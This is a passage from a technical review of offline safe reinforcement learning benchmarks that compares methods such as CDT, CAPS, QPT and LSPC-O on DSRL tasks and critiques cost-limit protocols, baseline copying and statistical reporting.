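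Like CPQ, BEAR-Lag barely moved in MetaDrive and far exceeded the cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium. BCQ-Lag was mostly unsafe, exceeding the limit on 30 tasks, but its cost could also change abruptly from one task to another. On MetaDrive's easy road, its cost was 5.01 times the limit in sparse traffic and 0.47 times the limit in dense traffic.

The explanation that Liu and colleagues give for these swings, errors in estimated cost, works through the penalty. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight, λ, during training. The simplest version of the rule is:

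λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ))

Ĉ is the estimated episodic cost of the current policy, κ is the limit and η is a small step size. The penalty grows when the estimate is above the limit and shrinks when it is below.

A constant error in the cost estimate would have a limited effect. If the limit is 20 and the estimate is always 12 too low, training settles where the estimate is 20 and the true cost is 32. On the cheetah's Velocity task, however, BCQ-Lag averaged 18 times the limit. For that to happen, the error has to grow as the policy changes, which is possible offline because no new experience corrects the estimates. The penalty can then fall to zero while the true cost is still rising. Overestimates keep raising the penalty until it outweighs the reward.

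CPQ reaches the same extremes for a different reason. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and learns about reward only from steps it estimates to be safe. If it overestimates danger almost everywhere, it has few steps left for learning about reward.

Even without estimation errors, the right penalty can be hard to find. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced O3SRL, which repeatedly picks a penalty weight from a short list and trains the policy a little further with it. The paper also reports results for policies trained with each weight held fixed. On the drone's Circle task, with a cost limit of 40, five fixed weights from lowest to highest gave raw costs of about 91, 88, 75, 3 and 0. O3SRL reached about 34 by switching between weights, and earned a reward of 0.65, against 0.52 for the best fixed weight that met the limit. This is only one task, but it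 shows how a modest error in the penalty could move a policy's cost from far above the limit to far below it.

### Progress since 2024

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC-O, a method that separates the search for safe actions from the search for reward. It first trains a generative model to reproduce recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a low estimated future cost. The model turns a list of 32 numbers into an action, and numbers close to zero should give typical safe actions. A second network is then trained to choose the numbers that lead to the most reward within a narrow range around zero.

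Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC-O on 28 of DSRL's 38 tasks using DSRL's limits, so its scores can be compared with the 2024 scores for the same tasks. They left out all of Safety-Gymnasium's Point tasks and the car's two Circle tasks.

| Tasks | BC-Safe: reward / cost | CDT: reward / cost | LSPC-O: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.29 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
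| Safety-Gymnasium (11 of 21) | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.27 |

LSPC-O's average cost was within the limit on all 28 tasks. In MetaDrive, it was safer than the older methods and earned much more reward. On the other two task families, it earned about as much reward as BC-Safe at a lower cost, but less reward than CDT.

QPT is the method reported to have stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, building on the same kind of sequence model as CDT. QPT adds learned estimates of future reward and cost, which steer the model towards high-reward, low-cost actions during training. In use, the model proposes several actions, rules out those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. QPT's average reward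 and cost were 0.42 and 0.69 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.62 and 0.60 in BulletSafetyGym, and 0.71 and 0.84 in MetaDrive.

Both newer methods still estimate cost with Q-functions, which Liu and colleagues blamed for the swings. But they also keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so it depends less on estimates for actions that are not in the data. Their results are consistent with the 2024 explanation, although neither study measures how accurate its cost estimates are.

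Hu and colleagues do not compare QPT with LSPC-O, and the published scores use different cost limits. A rough comparison is possible because LSPC-O does not take a cost limit as an input. If its raw cost was the same at all three of DSRL's limits, its average normalized cost of 0.29 on MetaDrive corresponds to a raw cost of about 5 per episode, or a normalized cost of 0.50 at QPT's limit of 10. By this estimate, LSPC-O had a lower cost than QPT on the MetaDrive tasks and earned about the same reward (0.72, against 0.71 for QPT). On the 11 shared Safety-Gymnasium tasks, QPT earned more reward (0.48, against 0.40 for LSPC-O). By the same conversion, LSPC-O would exceed a limit of 10 on seven of the 28 tasks, although it passes on all 28 under DSRL's protocol.

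### Is the suite close to its ceiling?

QPT reportedly met the safety limit of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks, so a better method could not increase the number of safe tasks at that limit. Its rewards are also close to the top of the scale on some tasks, with scores of at least 0.97 on the cheetah's and ant's Velocity tasks, the car's Run task and all three medium roads in MetaDrive.

In the comparison of nine methods by Hu and colleagues, those that met the limit earned little reward on the four Button tasks. The best rewards among them were 0.13 on Point's easier task, 0.04 on its harder one, and 0.05 and 0.01 on the car's two tasks. QPT's rewards on the car's tasks were −0.15 and −0.33, and LSPC-O's were also negative on both. A safe policy might do much better, but nobody has established the highest safe return for these tasks.

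Rewards on MetaDrive may be closer to the highest achievable than the average suggests. Its nine tasks use only three road layouts, and traffic density made little difference to the rewards of the two newer methods, LSPC-O and QPT. LSPC-O scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the easy road, 0.93 to 0.94 on the medium one and 0.50 to 0.54 on the hard one. QPT scored 0.65 to 0.70 on the easy road, 0.97 on all three medium tasks and 0.44 to 0.50 on the hard road. The methods are quite different, so their similar rewards could mean that safe driving earns no more than this on these roads, or that the recordings contain no better examples. In either case, the nine tasks give less independent evidence than nine separate roads would.

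### Eight tasks, three protocols

O3SRL's main results cover the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks at a limit of 5. O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on all eight, and it had the highest reward of any safe method on two. BC-Safe and CDT did badly in this comparison, but their results on the same eight tasks look very different in the other two studies.

| Comparison | Cost limit | Tasks where BC-Safe exceeded the limit | Tasks where CDT exceeded the limit |
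|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL (2024) | Average over 10, 20 and 40 | 2 | 3 |
| O3SRL (2025) | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| QPT (2026) | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Judging the methods against a stricter cost limit explains some of the difference between the first two rows, but not why both methods did best in the third, where the limit is as strict as the strictest in the first. It also doesn't explain why, on six of the eight tasks, BC-Safe had a higher raw cost when trained for a limit of 5 than for a limit of 10 (about 22 versus 4 on the ball's Run task). A lower limit leaves fewer trajectories to copy, which may have made the policy less reliable. The two studies may also have used different training settings, and it is not possible to tell from the scores alone which cause mattered more.

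O3SRL's perfect record also depends on the choice of tasks. On seven further Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, it met the limit on six and averaged 1.31 times the limit on the other, Point's easier Circle task. All seven are Circle or Velocity tasks, so the study did not test O3SRL on Goal, Button or Push, which have random layouts.

Leaving out tasks can also change how well older methods appear to perform. CDT's average cost is 1.06 over all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but 0.85 over the 11 that Koirala and colleagues used. Removing a single task can reverse a ranking. BCQ-Lag has a higher average cost than CPQ over the 21 tasks (3.29 against 2.79), but a lower one without the cheetah's Velocity task (2.55 against 2.89). The number of tasks on which a method stays within the cost limit is less sensitive to one extreme score, but it still depends on how many similar tasks the suite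 contains.

### Tuning that an offline user could not do

Like other offline RL work, DSRL relies on the simulator for tuning, which Liu and colleagues call an open problem for the field. They tuned the safety settings at a limit of 40, which is the middle limit in Safety-Gymnasium but the loosest in the other two families. Settings that suit a limit of 40 may not suit a limit of 10, so this tuning could have made some baselines look worse than necessary.

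Whether O3SRL produces a safe policy can depend on its settings. With a maximum penalty weight of 5, its policies kept cost within the limit on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. With a maximum of 2, they exceeded the limit on five, and cost on the drone's Circle task rose from 0.23 to 13.32 times the limit. Changing how often the method updated the weight also produced violations. The study used the same maximum and update interval for all its main results rather than tuning them for each task. But someone with only logged data would have no direct way to check which maximum was safe.

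Koirala and colleagues also kept most settings fixed, but on seven of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks they relaxed the restriction on the safe action range from 0.25 to 0.6 to improve performance against the baselines. They had room to do this because testing had shown that their method's cost was below the limit.

Hu and colleagues selected results most directly, by reporting the configuration with the highest reward among those with a measured normalised cost below 1. QPT's normalised cost is between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 of the 38 tasks and never above 1. Costs this close to 1 could result from a method designed to use its full allowance, but selecting configurations this way would also produce them.

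This kind of selection can be misleading because an unsafe policy may measure as safe by chance. Suppose ten configurations all have a true normalised cost of 1.1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each has about a 31% chance of measuring below 1. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is more than 97%, so a researcher who reports that one will usually present an unsafe policy as safe. Testing the selected policy again on fresh episodes would remove most of this bias, and reporting how many configurations were tried would help readers judge it, but the tuning would still not be offline.

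### What three training runs can support

All of these comparisons use three training runs per task. Testing each policy for more episodes would measure it more precisely, but would not show how often training goes wrong. Even if all three runs are safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

An average over three runs can hide a run that exceeds the cost limit. On the drone's Run task, O3SRL has a normalised cost of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, these figures imply that one run had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two had almost none. The study counts this result as safe. In the same comparison, CPQ's cost on the ball's Circle task is 1.11, with a standard deviation of 1.92, which implies that one run had a cost of about 3.3 times the limit and the other two again had almost none. The study counts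 this result as unsafe, although it differs from O3SRL's mainly in how far one run exceeded the limit.

The study later reported results for six runs, which it describes as the original three plus three more. The average on the drone's Run task hardly changed, at 0.74, but the average on its Circle task fell from 0.23 to 0.02. The six runs cannot include the original three with unchanged results, because the Circle average would be about 0.11 even if all three new runs scored a perfect zero. Either the original runs came out differently when repeated, or one of the figures is wrong.

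Results also vary between research groups. The O3SRL and QPT studies both tested FISOR and CAPS, a method that switches between several trained policies, on the same seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 10. Their safety verdicts differ for three of the 14 method-task pairs. For example, CAPS had a cost of 0.94 on Point's easier Circle task in one study and 2.10 in the other. Small differences in the number of tasks passed are therefore weak evidence that one method is safer. Large, consistent differences across many tasks, such as LSPC-O's advantage over CDT in MetaDrive, are more convincing.

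### Copied baselines

Copying published scores saves computation and can be done fairly. Koirala and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from DSRL and used the same limits. FISOR's published scores used stricter limits, but the costs they report for it are close to what rescaling the published costs to DSRL's limits would give. This conversion works because FISOR's policy does not depend on the limit, so it would not work for a method that trains a different policy for each limit. Even when the limits match, copied baselines keep the tuning they received in 2024, while the new method is newly tuned.

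A mismatch is harder to spot when a table mixes old and new scores. Hu and colleagues say they ran the baselines themselves, at a limit of 10. Yet their rewards and costs for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on all four Button tasks match DSRL's exactly, and DSRL's are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. Independent runs at a different limit would almost certainly not reproduce all 24 numbers. BCQ-Lag also has the same reward and cost, 0.53 and 8.35, on the harder Circle task for both the Point and Car agents, which suggests another copying error.

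Dividing costs by different limits can change a comparison greatly. On Point's easier Button task, DSRL reports a cost of 1.68 for CDT and 1.73 for BCQ-Lag, so the two are about equally unsafe. In the table by Hu and colleagues, CDT's cost is 7.17 and BCQ-Lag's is still 1.73. A reader of that table would conclude that CDT is about four times as unsafe as BCQ-Lag, but the gap may come entirely from the different limits.

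## Can one trained policy follow a changing cost limit?

A trained policy can take the cost limit as an input, and on some DSRL tasks its cost rises and falls with that limit. On the Goal and Button tasks, where the layout changes every episode, a widely used policy of this kind had nearly the same cost at every limit. Policies that take the limit as an input are useful wherever the limit changes after training. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a farm whose permitted use of water and nitrogen changes with regulations.

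Tests of such policies often merge three abilities: staying under the limit, using the slack that a looser limit gives, and responding in a small, predictable way to a small change in the limit. Suppose a car drives the Goal task under limits of 20, 40 and 80, and its cost is 15 each time. It stays under every limit, but changing the limit does nothing. A second car has costs of 18, 37 and 74 and reaches more goals as its cost rises, so it shows the first two abilities. Neither result shows what happens when an operator moves the limit from 20 to 22. The second car might not react at all, or its cost might jump to 37.

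### A sequence model with a shrinking budget

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on the decision transformer, which takes as input recent states and actions and the return still to be collected. CDT adds the cost still allowed as another input.

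During training, both numbers come from the recordings. At each step, the model receives the reward and cost that the recorded driver went on to collect, and it learns to predict that driver's action. In use, the operator supplies a starting value for each number. After every step, the program subtracts the reward and cost that the car has just received:

remaining return at t + 1 = remaining return at t − reward at t

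remaining cost at t + 1 = remaining cost at t − cost at t

The Goal example applies here too, with a target return of 40, a cost limit of 20 and a hazard on every second leg. Each leg adds 2.2 to the return and takes 50 steps. A detour around a hazard takes ten more steps, and driving through one adds 8 to the cost.

| Stage of the episode | Steps used | Return still to earn | Cost still allowed |
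|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40.0 | 20 |
| Clear leg | 50 | 37.8 | 20 |
| Blocked leg, driven through | 100 | 35.6 | 12 |
| Clear leg | 150 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Blocked leg, driven through | 200 | 31.2 | 4 |
| Fourteen more legs, with seven detours | 970 | 0.4 | 4 |

After two crossings, the remaining budget of 4 is too small for a third, so a policy that keeps to its budget drives around the other hazards. It finishes with a cost of 16 and a return of just over 40. The remaining budget only leads the model to imitate drivers who went on to incur a cost of about 4 from similar situations, so it doesn't force the car to avoid a third hazard. If the car drove through one, the remaining budget would fall to −4. No recording contains a negative remaining cost, so the model would have to extrapolate.

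The countdown also changes the constraint slightly. The limit κ applies to an average over episodes, but the countdown restarts at 20 in each episode, and unused allowance doesn't carry over. A policy that obeyed the countdown perfectly would therefore be somewhat more cautious than the CMDP requires.

### When the two targets conflict

An operator can easily ask for a return that no recorded driver achieved within the chosen cost limit. Suppose the limit is 20, and the best recorded run within it has a return of 40 and a cost of 16. If the operator asks for a return of 44, the model might produce a higher return but exceed the limit, or stay within the limit with a return below 44.

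Liu and colleagues resolve this by adding relabelled copies of recorded runs to the training data. For the impossible request above, they would copy the run with a return of 40 and a cost of 16, and add 4 to both its remaining return and its remaining cost at every step. The copy then starts with a return of 44 and a cost of 20, so the model learns to answer that request with the best run within the limit. They also have the policy sample its actions around a mean, and reward it slightly for keeping some randomness.

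These additions greatly reduced cost in tests on five BulletSafetyGym tasks at a limit of 10. CDT's normalised cost averaged 0.72, compared with 1.54 without the relabelled runs and 4.42 for a plain decision transformer with only a cost input. On the car's Run task, the plain version's cost was almost twelve times the limit, so giving a model the limit is not enough to keep its cost within it.

The relabelling assumes that a policy can reproduce the best recorded run. In the Goal task, this may not be possible if that run was lucky. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues sample from several runs near the best one and filter out isolated runs with unusually high return and low cost. Neither step would remove the effect of luck if lucky runs are common in the data.

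A return target is a value to reach, whereas a cost limit is an upper bound, so runs with costs of 4 and 19 both satisfy a limit of 20. CDT's ordinary training labels each run with its exact remaining cost, so a request for 20 tends to produce runs that cost about 20. If the policy misses equally often in both directions, about half its episodes exceed the limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the return target and the cost limit differently for this reason.

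Treating the cost limit as an upper bound is better for safety, but changing the limit may then have less effect on the policy's behaviour. If runs with a cost of 4 count as good examples for limits of 20, 40 and 80, a policy can learn the same cautious behaviour for all three. The incentive to use a higher limit then has to come from the reward, because the cost labels don't provide one.

SaFormer removes one of the operator's choices. Zhang and colleagues give the model both the original limit and the remaining cost, and it predicts which returns are feasible from there. At each step, it works as follows:

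1. It samples several possible values for the remaining return.
2. It proposes an action for each value.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates the future cost of each action and rejects those that exceed the remaining allowance.
4. The program executes the surviving action with the highest predicted return, or samples again if none survives.

The critic gives the limit a second way to influence behaviour, because it can rule out an action that is likely under the sequence model. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on walking robots with torque as the cost, the final cost fell as they tightened the limit. For limits outside the range of the recordings, they propose further training in the environment, which an offline user is trying to avoid.

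The recorded data make it hard to tell whether a policy adjusts to a changing cost limit or merely stays below it. In the HalfCheetah dataset described earlier, the 10th percentile and median costs differed by less than 1%, so a policy with one fixed cost just below that range would satisfy limits set at either value.

### Switching between a fast driver and a careful one

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) leaves the limit out of training altogether. Chemingui and colleagues train one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, along with a Q-function for each aim. At every step, both policies propose an action. CAPS keeps an action only if:

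cost so far + estimated future cost after the action ≤ κ

The estimate assumes that the careful policy takes over after that action. Among the actions that pass, CAPS chooses the one with the highest estimated return. If none passes, it chooses the one with the lowest estimated cost.

The rule checks only one action ahead, which can waste part of the budget. Suppose the car in the Goal example has already used 16 of its 20 when it reaches a third hazard, and that it can reverse direction instantly. Driving one step in and backing out would bring the total to 17, so CAPS lets the fast policy enter. Going two steps in and backing out would bring it to 19, which is also within the limit. Going three steps in would bring it to 21, which exceeds the limit, so the careful policy takes over and reverses. The car leaves with a total of 19, having used 3 on a crossing it didn't complete.

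Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound for an ideal version of this rule with perfect cost estimates. If at least one policy can meet κ from the starting state, then:

expected episodic cost ≤ κ + Tε

T is the number of steps in the episode, and ε is the most that the lowest achievable future cost can differ between two states that could follow the same action. In a deterministic system ε is zero, so the bound is κ. In a random system the bound can quickly become loose. For example, with 1,000 steps and a limit κ of 20, an ε of 0.02 doubles the bound to 40.

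A third approach makes the remaining budget part of the state. A car with a remaining budget of 12 is then in a different state from the same car in the same place with a budget of 4, and a value function estimates the best return for each combination. The feasible set described earlier extends to pairs of a state and a budget, where a pair is feasible if some policy can finish the episode without exceeding that budget.

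CAPS approximates the feasibility check with a single cost estimate, but its reward estimate ignores the budget. A value function conditioned on the budget could in principle account for a budget of 4 being too small for a full crossing, so the policy would avoid starting one. But it would need accurate estimates for many more combinations of state and budget, learned from the same recordings. Chemingui and colleagues mention constraint-conditioned policy optimisation, an online method that approximates value functions for limits absent from training, but it can collect new experience.

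### What counting safe tasks can show

CDT's first test of adaptation kept the target return fixed and varied the target cost. Liu and colleagues report that the actual cost tracked the target closely and stayed below it, levelling off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the recordings. A simpler policy that cloned actions, with the limit as an extra input, also adapted within the recorded range. Beyond that range, either its cost rose sharply or its reward fell. Each point on the published curves averages 20 episodes for each of three training runs. The curves do show how cost responds to a changing target, but they come from BulletSafetyGym tasks with little randomness in the layout.

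Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS and CDT on all 38 DSRL tasks, with six cost limits per task. They built one version of CAPS on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions, and another on a combination of soft actor-critic and behavior cloning (SAC+BC). The table gives the number of tasks on which each method stayed within the limit.

| Limit in Safety-Gymnasium / elsewhere | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
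|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 / 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 / 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS stayed within the limit more often than CDT at every setting. Chemingui and colleagues take this as evidence that CAPS adapts to different limits without retraining. The counts show compliance, but a policy that ignored the limit would also comply more often as the limit rose. For example, a policy with a constant cost of 15 would exceed a limit of 10 but stay within any limit of 20 or more.

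The comparison may also be a little unfair to CDT, which needs a target return as well as a target cost. Chemingui and colleagues found that the existing return targets had been chosen by hand for each task, with no stated method. For cost limits without a published return target, the researchers interpolated or extrapolated one. Some of CDT's violations may therefore come from return targets that were too high.

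The two policies inside CAPS also restrict how far it can adjust. In the car's easier Goal task, the careful IQL policy on its own had a cost of around 15. With that policy as the fallback, CAPS would not meet a limit of 10 on average, however well it switched. An IQL policy that Chemingui and colleagues trained separately for reward had a cost of only about 25. If the fast policy inside CAPS is similar, CAPS cannot use up a limit of 40 or 80.

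CAPS's published score on that task fits this explanation. Its normalised cost, averaged over limits of 20, 40 and 80, is 0.38, which is what a policy with a constant cost of about 13 would get. The average alone does not prove that the cost was constant, but it suggests that CAPS made little use of the looser limits.

Adding policies with intermediate trade-offs, which might widen or smooth the range, did not consistently improve compliance. Under DSRL's usual limits, the IQL version stayed within the average limit on 34 tasks with two policies, 35 with four and 32 with eight, so Chemingui and colleagues preferred the simpler two-policy version. These counts measure only compliance, so they don't rule out a smoother response with more policies.

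### A cost target with little effect

*Certified Safety Curation* includes a more revealing test of CDT. The study trained it on the full recordings for fifteen DSRL tasks, with three training runs per task. It then ran each policy for 100 episodes at several cost targets, the lowest of which was 5. The budgets, which are the cost limits in this study, were 20 for the Velocity tasks and 25 for navigation. The table gives raw costs for six of the tasks.

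| Task | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target 15 | Target equal to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, Velocity | 5.0 | 5.4 | not tested | 5.6 |
| Swimmer, Velocity | 6.9 | 11.4 | not tested | 21.5 |
| Point, harder Circle | 10.2 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 32.2 |
| Car, easier Goal | 40.9 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Point, harder Goal | 51.7 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| Point, easier Button | 100.4 | 101.0 | 104.4 | 101.2 |

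The swimmer shows why compliance and response need separate scores. Its cost always exceeds the target, but only by about 1.5 to 2, so the target still works fairly well as a control. An operator who knew the size of the error could ask for 18 to get about 20. In contrast, the cheetah's cost is about equal to the lowest target and well below the other two, but it hardly changes when the target rises from 5 to 20. This may be sensible, because the cheetah can earn almost the highest recorded return without speeding and would gain little from a higher limit.

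On all four Goal tasks and all four Button tasks, CDT exceeded the budget at every target, with costs from 1.2 to 4.6 times the budget. On the easier Goal task for Car, reducing the target from 25 to 5 slightly increased the cost. On the harder Goal task for Point, lowering the target reduced the cost somewhat, but even the lowest cost was about twice the budget.

The study counts a policy as safe if its cost is within the task's budget, even if the cost exceeds the target given to the policy. By this standard, lowering the target helps on some tasks. CDT was safe on five of the fifteen tasks when the target equaled the budget, and on seven when the best target was chosen for each task. On five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a budget of 10, a target of 2 brought every policy within the budget, but four of the policies still had costs between 6.6 and 9.4, more than three times the target.

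An operator can meet a cost limit by giving the policy a lower one, but has to know how far the policy will overshoot. The swimmer's error was small and fairly constant, while Point's error on the Circle task ranged from about 4 to 7. Measuring these errors requires test episodes, which someone with only recorded data cannot run safely.

### Selecting recordings with a guarantee

The main proposal in *Certified Safety Curation* is to control safety by choosing the training data. It is meant for cases where nobody can write down a reliable cost function, but a person can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded its budget. The selection works in four stages:

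1. Comparisons between clips train a network to assign a safety value to each state. The network learns values whose sum is higher for the safer clip.
2. The average value over a trajectory becomes that trajectory's score.
3. A random sample of 200 trajectories, each labelled only as within or over budget, helps choose the lowest acceptable score.
4. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the trajectories that pass.

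The third stage provides the guarantee. It first tests whether more than a quarter of the trajectories with the top 15% of scores could be unsafe. If the test rejects that possibility, the procedure lowers the threshold and tests again. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed. If the top 15% fails, it keeps a cautious selection and marks it as uncertified.

Suppose 200 of 2,000 trajectories are labelled. The top 15% contains 300 trajectories, of which about 30 will be labelled. If at least 76 of the 300 were unsafe, then on average at least about eight of those 30 would be unsafe, and the probability of four or fewer would be below 10%. The procedure would therefore accept the selection if four or fewer of the 30 were unsafe and reject it if five or more were.

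The procedure is formally guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe. The chance comes from the random draw of the 200 labels. The guarantee doesn't require accurate safety scores, because poor scores make certificates rarer without making false ones more likely overall.

The chance that a given certificate is wrong can be higher than that 10%. In the study's many repeated draws for the car's easier Goal task, about a third produced a certificate, and 13% of those certificates were false. For the ant's Velocity task, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and every one was false. A certificate is therefore weak evidence when the dataset almost always fails to produce one.

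The guarantee also covers only the selected data. A policy cloned from that data can still make its own mistakes, even when most of the examples are safe. In one case, only 14.5% of the selected swimmer trajectories were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20.

With these settings, the procedure certified its selections for only four of the fifteen tasks: the Velocity tasks for the cheetah and walker, and the easier Goal task for Point and for the car. Policies cloned from its selections, certified or not, stayed within budget on twelve tasks. BC-Safe also stayed within budget on twelve, but it needs a label for every trajectory. Policies cloned from the same number of trajectories as BC-Safe, but picked at random, were unsafe on fourteen tasks.

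The policies cloned from selected data stayed within the cost limit on three of the four Button tasks, but their returns there were very low: −0.1 on Point's easier task, and 1.0 and −0.9 on the two Car tasks. On Point's harder task, their return was 4.4, but their cost was 28 against a limit of 25. CDT had much higher returns on both Point tasks, but its costs were several times the limit. These tests also used the benchmark's own cost function in place of a person to generate the clip comparisons and the labels. Real people might be less consistent, and they would have to make about 1,000 comparisons in addition to the 200 judgements.

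### Does the input or the data set the caution?

The study then trained CDT on the certified selections, with three selections for each of the four tasks and three training runs for each selection. All 36 policies stayed within budget. However, only two of these tasks are among the eight on which CDT had failed at every target, and the other two were already safe. None of the Button tasks received a certificate, so the result does not show that selecting data would make CDT safe on those tasks.

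On the two Goal tasks, the retrained CDT policies went from far over the cost limit of 25 to far under it. Cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8 for the car and from 36.8 to 5.4 for Point. Return also fell sharply, from 26.1 to 7.5 for the car and from 20.2 to 5.2 for Point. BC-Safe earned higher returns, about 10 on each task, while also staying well within the limit.

The study also certified selections under a looser rule that allowed up to 40% unsafe trajectories. Together, the selections roughly show how results change with the composition of the data. The table gives CDT's results on the easier Goal tasks.

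| Car: unsafe share of data | Car: cost | Car: return | Point: unsafe share of data | Point: cost | Point: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 6.8 | 7.5 | 12% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 21% | 5.2 | 10.5 | 14% | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 12.0 | 9.3 | 24% | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 29% | 17.5 | 14.6 | 28% | 28.7 | 19.3 |
| 32% | 18.9 | 15.5 | 30% | 53.5 | 20.2 |
| 36% | 36.2 | 23.2 | 32% | 45.7 | 21.0 |

For the car, doubling the unsafe share of the data raised the cost from 6.8 to 36.2. A fivefold change in the cost target changed the cost by about 3, in the wrong direction. On this task, the data clearly affected the policy's caution far more than the target did. But the data did not give precise control. Raising the unsafe share from 24% to 28% increased Point's cost from 6.8 to 28.7, and every new setting required retraining.

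The selections also differ in size, because a stricter threshold keeps fewer trajectories. The control with randomly chosen data used behaviour cloning, so it cannot show how much a smaller dataset alone would change CDT's results. The study also had to turn off CDT's relabelling for the selected data. Doing the same on the full data raised the costs, to 52.1 for the car and 47.0 for Point, so turning it off cannot explain the improvement.

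*Certified Safety Curation* attributes CDT's flat response to the recordings. On this account, the data do not contain the trade-off between return and cost that CDT is meant to learn, so a lower target cannot produce behaviour that no driver demonstrated. This is hard to reconcile with the result for BC-Safe, which learned from the same recordings and drove the car at a cost of 9. The data must contain examples of cautious driving, even if some of the low-cost runs were lucky.

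The return target is another possible explanation. High return and low cost occur together mainly in lucky runs, so a model asked for both may drive straight for the goal even when a hazard is in the way. CDT's return for the car stayed between 24.8 and 26.1 at every cost target, more than twice BC-Safe's, which is consistent with a policy that responds mostly to the return target. If so, removing high-return, high-cost runs from the data would make the policy safer by removing much of the behaviour that the return target prompts.

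The results with the looser rule partly support this explanation. Plain cloning, which has no return target, stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections, compared with 14 for CDT. The study suggests that cloning averages out a minority of unsafe runs, while conditioning on return steers a model toward the runs with the highest return. A sweep that lowered the return and cost targets together would test the explanation directly. If the car then drove more carefully, the data already contained the information it needed, and the operator had set conflicting targets.

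Selecting data does not prevent every violation. On BulletSafetyGym's Run task for the car, a policy cloned from all the recordings was already safe, but CDT exceeded the cost limit of 10. Even after CDT trained on a selection with only 5% unsafe trajectories, one of its three runs had a cost of 11.1. The problem here seems to be how CDT uses its targets, since the simpler cloning method was safe even with the full data.

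The answer therefore depends on the task. The cost input changed behaviour considerably for the swimmer and Point's harder Circle task, while the choice of recordings did so for the two easier Goal tasks. The retraining results cover only one budget per task, so they don't show whether CDT would respond to its cost target after learning from better data.

### How small a change can the tests detect?

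None of these tests measures how a policy responds to small changes in the limit. DSRL's limits double at each step, and the two closest settings for CAPS differ by a third. Most of the published results also only count the tasks that stay within the limit, so they don't show how much the policy's cost changes when the limit does.

Variation between runs would hide a small response to a changed limit. *Certified Safety Curation* reports that CDT's cost on Point's easier Circle task, with a target of 25, was 6.1 in the main comparison and 13.2 in the sweep. That gap is much larger than the difference between the costs at targets of 5 and 15, which were 4.2 and 5.1. For the car's easier Goal task, the 95% interval around CDT's average cost of 36.9 extends 10 in each direction. With that much uncertainty, the effect of moving the limit from 20 to 22 would be undetectable, even if the policy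 changed its cost by exactly 2.

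## Can current suites test safety preferences richer than one cost limit?

DSRL's standard datasets cannot test richer safety preferences because they record a single summed cost per step. Researchers have extended them with comparisons between clips and with separate costs for different harms, and each of these tests part of the problem.

In this work, "preference" can mean training data, as when a person watches two clips and picks the better one. It can also mean a setting that an operator uses to tell a trained policy how much each kind of harm matters.

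If the manager of a delivery company always prefers driving clips of a speeding car to clips of a colliding one, a method that learns from these choices may produce a policy that avoids collisions more strictly than speeding. If the manager then wants less speeding when it snows, the policy has no setting to change, so the manager has to judge clips again and an engineer has to train a new policy. Conversely, a policy could accept separate limits for collisions and speeding without anyone comparing clips.

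### Turning recorded costs into feedback

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) studies preferences as training data. Its method, PreSa, learns without rewards or costs. It uses pairs of clips labelled by which one shows better task performance, and a safe or unsafe label on each clip.

For the DSRL tests, the researchers generated this feedback from recorded rewards and costs, not from human judgments. They drew 10,000 random pairs of clips for each task and marked the clip with the higher reward in each pair as better. They labelled a clip safe if its cost was within the cost limit, scaled down to the clip's length. For example, with a limit of 20 for a 1,000-step episode, a 100-step clip is safe if its cost is at most 2.

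This scaling makes the labels stricter than the limit. A car that crosses two hazards in an episode, spending 8 steps in each, has an episodic cost of 16, which is within a limit of 20. But a 100-step clip containing either crossing has a cost of 8 and is labeled unsafe. With the same total cost, all the clips would be labeled safe only if the cost were spread thinly over the episode.

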